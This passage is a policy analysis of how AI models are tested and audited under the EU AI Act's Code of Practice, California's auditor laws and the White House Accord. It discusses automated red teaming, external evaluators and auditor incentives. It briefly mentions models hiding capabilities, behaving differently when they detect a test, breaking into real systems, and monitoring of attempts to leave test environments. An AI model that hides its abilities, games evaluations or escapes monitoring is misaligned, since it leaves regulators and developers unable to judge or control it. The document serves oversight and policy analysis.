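Industry has a close relationship with CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and told it to help companies develop voluntary standards. CAISI based the draft partly on its experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations. According to NIST, CAISI hosted members of the international network and representatives of industry and other technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025, a month before publishing the draft, to discuss automated evaluations. Companies know how these tests work in practice, so excluding them would make the guidance worse, but they also benefit if the accepted test is cheap and quick.

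Anyone could object to the draft by email during the 60-day comment period, but CAISI's announcement does not promise a reply. CAISI does not plan to publish the comments, although it may have to disclose them if someone asks. The coalition and Princeton posted their own comments, so the public can read those. If a company asked CAISI to drop a recommendation for human checking, the coalition might never learn of it.

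NIST has been more open with a separate "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text meant to help standards bodies. It told commenters that their submissions would become part of the public record. NIST intends the draft to fit with ISO/IEC standards on testing. At ISO and the IEC, national standards bodies appoint experts and vote on drafts, so a campaign group that wants a human-testing requirement generally has to persuade its national body first. That takes time and staff, which large developers can spare more easily than a housing charity can.

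## What the EU's AI rules require of model testing

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", whereas NIST's guidance is voluntary. Systemic risk is risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely through the products built on them. According to the European Commission, only a few companies have such models.

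### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a developer to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also conduct and document adversarial testing, including red teaming, to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article makes the developer responsible for this work but does not specify whether people or software must do it. A developer could probably meet the adversarial testing duty with an automated attacker such as GPT-Red, provided the method was good enough and the developer documented it.

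Technical standards for these duties will take three years or more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Until then, developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. But under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

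Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has not signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Methods and evaluation teams

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at points it chooses, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power. These evaluations, which can be automated, are exempt from the chapter's detailed quality rules. Before release, the developer must complete a full assessment that follows those rules and covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks;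 and large-scale manipulation. The developer can also automate tests in the full assessment, but they must meet the quality rules.

The examples of acceptable methods include question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and human uplift studies. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do something, for instance by comparing novices with and without access to it. Of the methods listed, only uplift studies clearly require people, who take part as subjects rather than testers. Because the list contains only examples, a developer can omit uplift studies if its other methods suit the risk.

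The developer must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, but the Code does not reserve this work for human red teams.

Most of the quality rules specify what testing must achieve. Tests must be accurate, reproducible and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside testing. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must reduce the chance that the model hides what it can do. Two suggested ways to show that a test is accurate are reading transcripts in detail and reporting how often human annotators agree, but neither is compulsory.

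The rules' clearest requirement about people is that the evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable evidence would be a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. A team assessing biological weapons risk therefore needs someone who understands biology, even if software writes and grades every test. However, the rules do not require that person to invent an attack or read a minimum number of responses.

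The team must also have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. OpenAI's testers reportedly had only days in early 2025, before the Code existed. The team needs enough staff, computing power and access to the model as well. Where appropriate, that access covers the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards.

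### External evaluators and the two exceptions

Before release, the developer must normally have qualified external evaluators test the model too. An independent evaluator is a "natural or legal person", meaning a human being or an organisation, that does not depend on the developer financially or operationally and reaches its own conclusions. An AI model is neither, so Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment could not meet this requirement. A firm that ran only automated tests could qualify if it had enough expertise in the risk. The Code does not specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from the developer before the evaluator counts as dependent.

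One exception to the need for outside testers covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, so automated scores can help exempt a model from outside testing. The exception should seldom cover a company's most capable new model, which will usually score higher, but it could cover a model with a dangerous ability that the benchmarks miss.

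The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code does not say how large that allowance should be.

After release, the developer must give external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The developer cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had weaker protection when it reviewed Anthropic's confidential risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

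### Who approves the risk decision

The developer must define in advance what risk it will accept, include a safety margin, and proceed only if the model's risks are acceptable. The Code requires the developer to assign responsibility for overseeing how it manages risk, managing the risks themselves, monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The Code does not specify who must decide whether to proceed.

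A company can comply by making a board committee responsible for oversight and the executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risks and cannot also run research or products. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, provides the final check. This keeps some of the separation that Meta reduced when it gave product teams control of most launches.

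The rules do not require the chief risk officer to have a veto. A risk report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. A company could apparently comply even if its chief executive could overrule everyone except the board, as OpenAI's can. It would still have to tell the regulator how it made the decision and whether external evaluators influenced it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the assignment of responsibilities as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

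The table groups the main requirements by whether they concern people, independence from the developer or product teams, or the results testing must achieve.

| Requirement | Type of duty | Must a person do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable methods, including open-ended testing | Results | Not specified |
| Human uplift studies | People | Yes, but the studies are optional |
| Accurate and reproducible tests | Results | Not specified |
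| Qualified teams with enough time and access | People | Yes, but they can automate the tests |
| External evaluators | Independence | A person or organisation, which can automate the tests |
| Release only if the risks are acceptable | Results | Not specified |
| Assigned responsibility for risk | People and independence | Yes |

### A model tested only by an automated attacker

Suppose a company that has signed the Code develops a model more capable than any it has released. Three security engineers spend ten business days running an automated attacker, which makes 100,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards. An AI grader scores the responses, and the engineers document everything. The company does no other testing and releases the model because the attack success rate is below the company's limit.

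| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing under Article 55 | Probably met | The article does not require human attackers |
| Testing safeguards under attack | Probably met | The attacker tried to defeat them |
| Measuring what the model can do | Failed | The tests covered only whether the safeguards held |
| Subject knowledge on the team | Failed | Nobody knew enough about biological weapons, for example |
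| External evaluators | Failed | The company did not look for any |
| Open-ended testing | Unclear | The attacker was flexible, but people had set its goals |
| Enough time | Unclear | Twenty business days is a suggestion, not a minimum |
| Accurate results | Unclear | Nobody checked the grader |

Hiring human red teamers would not necessarily correct any of the three failures. The company could instead meet all three requirements by adding specialists to the team, running automated capability tests on a version without safeguards, and paying an independent firm to attack the model with the firm's own software. Nobody would have to write an attack by hand. The Code therefore guarantees some human expertise and some independence, but not human red teaming.

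It is harder to settle whether automated testing can count as open-ended. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could argue that an attacker with fixed goals will not find a new kind of harm. The company could reply that software can suggest goals too, as the models in Microsoft's Clarity do.

The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods could also count against relying on human testers. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond common best practice. If automated attackers clearly outperformed people in a fair comparison, a company that used only human red teamers might fail to meet the requirement.

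The company must show that the grader's results are free from methodological faults. It does not have to use human labels, but it would struggle to establish the grader's error rates without them. The AI Office could look for mistakes itself, because the company must send it at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 0.5% of attacks succeeded, as in the earlier worked example, a sample of five would have only a 2.5% chance of including a successful one. The AI Office can request more, and would need about 600 for a 95% chance.

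### Who decides what the rules mean

The developer first writes its own safety framework, chooses the risk levels and judges whether a model is acceptable. It must then give the AI Office the framework and a report on each model, normally without redactions. In the report, the developer must explain how testers scored the evaluations and state whether it uses the model to evaluate other models. The AI Office should therefore be able to learn how much of the testing the developer automated, although the public may see only a summary.

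The AI Office has begun to tell developers how it interprets the Code. At a meeting in July 2026, it said that risk assessments can include data on how people use a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. It also said developers could rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses generally let a developer judge a model by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models.

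External evaluators are another priority. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The AI Office had presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other organisations are similar. Workshop participants will discuss whether evaluators should disclose what a developer redacted and whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

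The Commission treats external evaluation as a legal duty for every developer of such a model, whether or not it signed the Code. Its October report bases the duty on Article 55(1)(b). But that paragraph, as it appears in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, only requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and does not mention outside evaluators. The Commission can argue that a proper assessment of a very capable model needs independent testers, though Meta, which has not signed, could reply that it can assess the risks adequately without them.

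Standards bodies may eventually have more influence than the Code. A developer that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The AI Office would therefore find it hard to insist on human testers if a standard accepted automated tests alone, and developers would find human checks hard to avoid if a standard specified them.

The AI Office can issue guidance on testing without waiting for a standard, and signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with its guidance. The Office could state that it expects people to label a random sample of an AI grader's decisions, and it could list the risks for which it expects specialists to attack the model themselves.

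### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The amendments that delayed Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models. The AI Office can now request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

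Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks or because the developer has provided insufficient information. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the developer's staff have. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

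The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train a model to pass them, but it does not stop the model from recognising a test.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcement work (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Even with their help, the office will probably have to automate much of any testing it does.

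The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It reports that one set of requests covered external evaluations, security and monitoring after release. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

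OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies contacted, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about the incidents in which their models had broken into real systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

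The short reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice are of little use unless developers have monitoring that can detect a breach. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the period starts only when it learns that its model was involved. Anthropic did not discover one break-in for about seven months.

Virkkunen said requests for information come first and investigations may follow. The Commission does not seem to have fined any developer under Article 55 by early December.

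### Complaints about cost and discretion

*AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that some developers object to the cost of the required evaluations and fear for their intellectual property. Delay is another concern. A company that spent 20 business days looking for an external evaluator and then gave it 20 more to test the model would need eight weeks, which is a long time for a company that releases models often.

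The Code reduces these burdens by letting a developer look for evaluators while it is still training the model, reuse earlier assessments that remain suitable, and skip external evaluation of a model that is similarly safe. It also requires evaluators who need confidential information to agree to protect it. A developer acting in good faith can submit an interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. It is harder to cut the time specialists need to design the tests and understand the results.

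Campaigners complain that the rules give developers and the Commission too much discretion. The European think tank interface wanted external assessment by default, with developers exempt only if they could not find a qualified assessor after searching for four weeks. The final Code is close to this, but it gives the four-week search as an example and adds the exception for similarly safe models. The think tank also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would go further than the scoring system now under discussion.

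In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) similarly objected that the draft let the Commission decide how long each of its own evaluations would last. Uuk was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Evaluators may need longer if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The final regulation still sets no minimum length, although the Code suggests 20 business days for developers' evaluations.

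Uuk also thought the draft's test of experts' independence was too weak. It covered contracts with AI companies over the previous 12 months, whereas the EU's medicines regulator bars experts who worked for the industry in the previous three years. The final regulation requires experts to declare their interests and allows the Commission to dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt, but the look-back period is still "at least" 12 months. A much longer period could exclude many of the few people able to do the work, and Uuk proposed allowing experts to come straight from AI companies until August 2028.

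Uuk asked the Commission to publish a summary of what each evaluation finds. The final regulation's chapter on evaluations does not require this, so the public may never learn whether the Commission accepted a safety assessment based mostly on automated tests.

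## Outside auditors in California law and the White House Accord

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to use outside evaluators and to follow quality rules for their tests. American policymakers also turned to outside evaluators in 2026, but they mostly did not specify which methods to use. California passed two laws about who may audit AI systems, and six companies signed a White House Accord promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

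President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-teaming results, whether people or software had done the testing. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term in January 2025, according to CGTN (2026).

### The two California laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, which creates an official status for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. Press accounts conflict over who wrote the bills. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes Bauer-Kahan as behind both.

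Under SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), California's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify as IVOs. It must consider whether an applicant has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. Those companies can pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the results.

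Applicants must list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use. This should let the agency see how much of the work an applicant plans to automate, but the law sets no limit on automation.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive to hire one is the possible effect on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. An audit could also count against a developer that ignored a fault the auditor had found.

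AB 1405 imposes mandatory rules only on auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that tested a model by attacking it, without assessing those controls, would apparently not have to register.

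SB 53, passed in 2025, is the main state law for developers of the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own ways of managing risk and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would therefore judge a company largely by rules the company wrote.

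AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than SB 813. Auditors cannot assess their own work, or assign to an audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a role at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People conducting an audit cannot seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred auditors from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to join the company next year has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of these rules.

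After each audit, the auditor must give the company a report covering the results, the evidence for them and ways to correct any deficiencies. The report must also describe the audit's limits, including material gaps in the auditor's access. This information would be useful to a regulator or a rival evaluator, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

The auditor must also sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. This falls short of sign-off on a release, because the statement does not cover whether the model is safe, and the auditor can be a corporation, so no named person has to answer for the result.

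Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward some of their deadlines in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Auditors must register | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

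### What a California auditor could automate

An auditor could probably comply with both laws while automating every test of the model. Neither law requires human red teaming or a minimum amount of reading by people. AB 1405 does require the people assigned to an audit to collectively have the necessary knowledge, and the auditor must exercise "professional judgment" in planning and conducting the audit and reporting the conclusions.

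A firm that only ran a standard benchmark and forwarded the score would struggle to show that it had exercised any judgment. It would have a much better case if its specialists had chosen the benchmark, considered what it missed and interpreted the score, even if none of them had read any of the model's responses.

But a full covered audit would require more than testing the model, because the auditor must also report whether the company followed its own safety protocols. If a protocol required two biologists to examine certain results before release, running more prompts would not show whether they had. The auditor would need the company's records, and perhaps interviews with the biologists. An AI model could search the records, but someone would still have to judge whether the biologists had examined the results or merely signed a form.

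AB 1405 may also encourage automated testing indirectly. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. Much of the detailed shared guidance so far, including NIST's draft, concerns automated benchmarks, so an auditor can more easily cite a recognised method for a benchmark than for an open-ended conversation with a model.

### The November recommendations

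Newsom's order also required the Government Operations Agency to recommend by 16 November changes to California's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider whether IVOs should be embedded onsite at large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations, and whether IVOs should verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.

The agency consulted four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Their advice contributed to the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

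The report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline audit standards. Independent testing would become compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators unredacted findings. Regulators would then see more of these findings than the public can see of METR's reviews of Anthropic.

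The governor's announcement does not mention placing auditors onsite. UA.News reports that IVOs would have sufficient access to the models and conduct ongoing assessments, and they could presumably do this remotely. An auditor's location makes little difference to automated tests but matters more for the human part of an audit, because someone onsite can ask an engineer why a test was dropped or find out whether anyone has been reading the alerts.

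Ongoing assessment would probably require a lot of automation, because no team could read everything a model produces during months of training. The amount of human checking would depend on the procedures that IVOs wrote and the state accepted. The state could, for example, make human checks of AI graders a condition of an IVO's licence.

The state would also be able to revoke the licences of auditors who lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report suggests that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors.

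None of this is law yet. The Legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsom will soon leave office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, but he does not mention auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk. State law defines this as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. The report therefore does not cover chatbots that harm children's mental health, although Microsoft's red team bases one of its main arguments for human testers on that kind of harm. Its coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

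### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

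The Accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
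3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. None of the Accord's four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

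An auditor could probably meet the third layer with automated tests alone. If an auditor uses software to stage 300 independent attempts to leave a test environment and the company's monitoring catches all of them, then by the rule of three the monitoring probably misses fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind. This would be a good test of the monitoring, much better than having people read old transcripts. Automation suits this task because the auditor already knows which attempts the monitoring should catch.

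The weakness is in the words "as intended", because the company decides what it intends. Before August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. An auditor who tested only the runs OpenAI meant to monitor might have passed the controls. A person could have found the gap by asking which runs had no monitoring. Software could also have found it by comparing lists of monitored runs and all runs, but only if someone had thought to make the comparison and OpenAI had supplied both lists.

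The Accord is also unenforceable. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a light approach and contrasts it with a voluntary scheme Trump ordered in June for the government to examine models before release. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

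CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House announced dates for putting the Accord into practice. SpaceX now represents xAI, which it owns.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
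| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies can therefore hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor that starts in December could help shape those standards, which might improve them, but it would later judge controls it had helped design. AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing systems they materially designed. That rule would probably not apply here, because the Accord is not a state law and an audit of compliance with it would not be a covered audit.

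The White House announced the December deadline four weeks in advance, although the companies had known since September that they would need an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with METR, so they may find an auditor easily. The other companies may find it harder to recruit people with the right expertise in time. An auditing firm with ready-made automated tests could start sooner than one that had to design a new study.

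The table compares the American schemes.

| | California's two laws | November recommendations | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use an auditor? | No | Yes, if the Legislature agrees | Six companies have promised to |
| Who sets the standards? | Auditors, following industry standards where they exist | The state | The companies |
| Who receives the findings? | The company | State regulators | A committee of the company's board |
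| Could an auditor automate all the tests? | Yes, but people must plan and interpret them | It depends on the procedures IVOs write | Probably |

### Licensed private verifiers and the rating agencies

The idea behind the November recommendations is older than California's laws. Hadfield, one of the four advisers, proposed a version of it in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, promotes a similar plan. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Keller Scholl, describes the common elements. The government sets the outcomes AI developers must achieve and licenses private IVOs to check that they do. Developers who choose to take part and get an IVO's certificate gain partial protection from lawsuits. An IVO that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence.

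This division of labour has advantages. Elected governments have the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, but few employ enough people who can test an advanced model, and even the EU has only a small evaluation unit. Private verifiers could recruit specialists and change their methods without waiting for a new law, and competition would give them a reason to develop better tests. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also argues that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl doubts this, because solid evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept vaccines out of politics.

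Scholl's main objection is that IVOs would have the same financial incentives as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate them. If an agency would not give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away and too small to threaten them, while a strict agency lost business immediately. Scholl therefore expects IVOs to check only the minimum that the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

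A developer could benefit from shopping around for auditors even if every auditor were honest. If each auditor has an 80% chance of failing a particular unsafe model, the model has a 20% chance of passing a single audit. If the developer can try three auditors and use the best result, that chance rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³), assuming the auditors make independent mistakes. California's two laws do not require developers to disclose audits they commissioned and then abandoned. Requiring them to disclose every auditor they hire would remove much of this advantage.

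Automation would make it easier for auditors to compete on price. Once an auditor has built a set of tests, running them for another client costs little, whereas every uplift study or expert red-team exercise needs people to carry it out. A developer choosing between two licensed auditors would have little commercial reason to pay for that work unless state standards or the developer's insurers or customers required it.

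The comparison with rating agencies is imperfect, because a developer whose model causes a disaster may suffer serious losses and so has some reason to want an accurate audit. Scholl points out that the same incentive did not protect the banks, which knew they were taking risks. Some customers may also see a lightly tested model as more useful, because they would not bear all the harm it caused.

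Assigning auditors at random would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. But the state could keep auditors competing by assigning more work to those that performed best. To measure performance, it could plant faults in a model, give every auditor the same model, and count the faults each one found. An auditor that relied wholly on automation would then do well if its software worked, but the test would only measure how well it found the kinds of faults the state had thought to plant.

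California has adopted only parts of the original idea. SB 813 lets the state recognise private verifiers, but it does not set safety outcomes for developers or give them firm protection from lawsuits. The November recommendations would add state standards and make verification compulsory, so developers could no longer avoid an audit. Scholl's objection would still apply if developers could choose and pay their own auditors.

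### Why auditors may turn to software

Some evaluators already feel the pressure that Scholl predicts. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had made a similar point: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

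Neither account shows that an evaluator changed a finding. The pressure could also have smaller effects, such as a gentler summary or a decision not to ask for sensitive records. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may prefer a standard benchmark, because a company can dispute a specialist's opinion more easily than a score. But a test the state chose in advance would also leave an evaluator less room to go easy on a client than its own judgment would. Automation can therefore protect an auditor's independence if someone else chooses the test and the pass mark.

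Limited access may have a stronger effect. An evaluator that can only send prompts to a model can still run thousands of automated attacks, but it cannot check how the company trained the model or whether its staff followed the safety rules. METR had even less access when it reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument, because it worked from a written report.

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and choose evaluators who have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.

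Short deadlines, such as the few days that OpenAI's testers reportedly had in 2025, also encourage auditors to automate. Suppose an auditor has two specialists and five working days, and each specialist reads one response a minute for six hours a day. Together they can read 3,600 responses, which is less than 4% of the total if their software produces 100,000. An auditor in this position could hardly avoid letting a model grade most of the results, although the evaluators quoted here did not blame deadlines for automation.

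Paying evaluators differently would relieve some of the pressure. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators through a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. A common fund would not lengthen deadlines or give evaluators better access, so a law would have to address those separately.

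Requiring audits by law could help, because companies could no longer turn evaluators away altogether. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can also prevent testing that is only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with the law. Both could be right, depending on where the law sets the minimum. If an automated benchmark satisfies the law, many companies will probably do no further testing.

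O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also advise auditors to bring in experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, and to examine the incentives inside AI companies. Automated tests of a model would reveal little about whether a manager's bonus depended on an early release.

California could make these constraints visible without another law. AB 1405 already requires auditors to report gaps in their access, and it lets the Government Operations Agency adopt regulations needed to carry it out. The agency could ask auditors to report how many days they had, which versions of the model they could test, and how many responses a person read.
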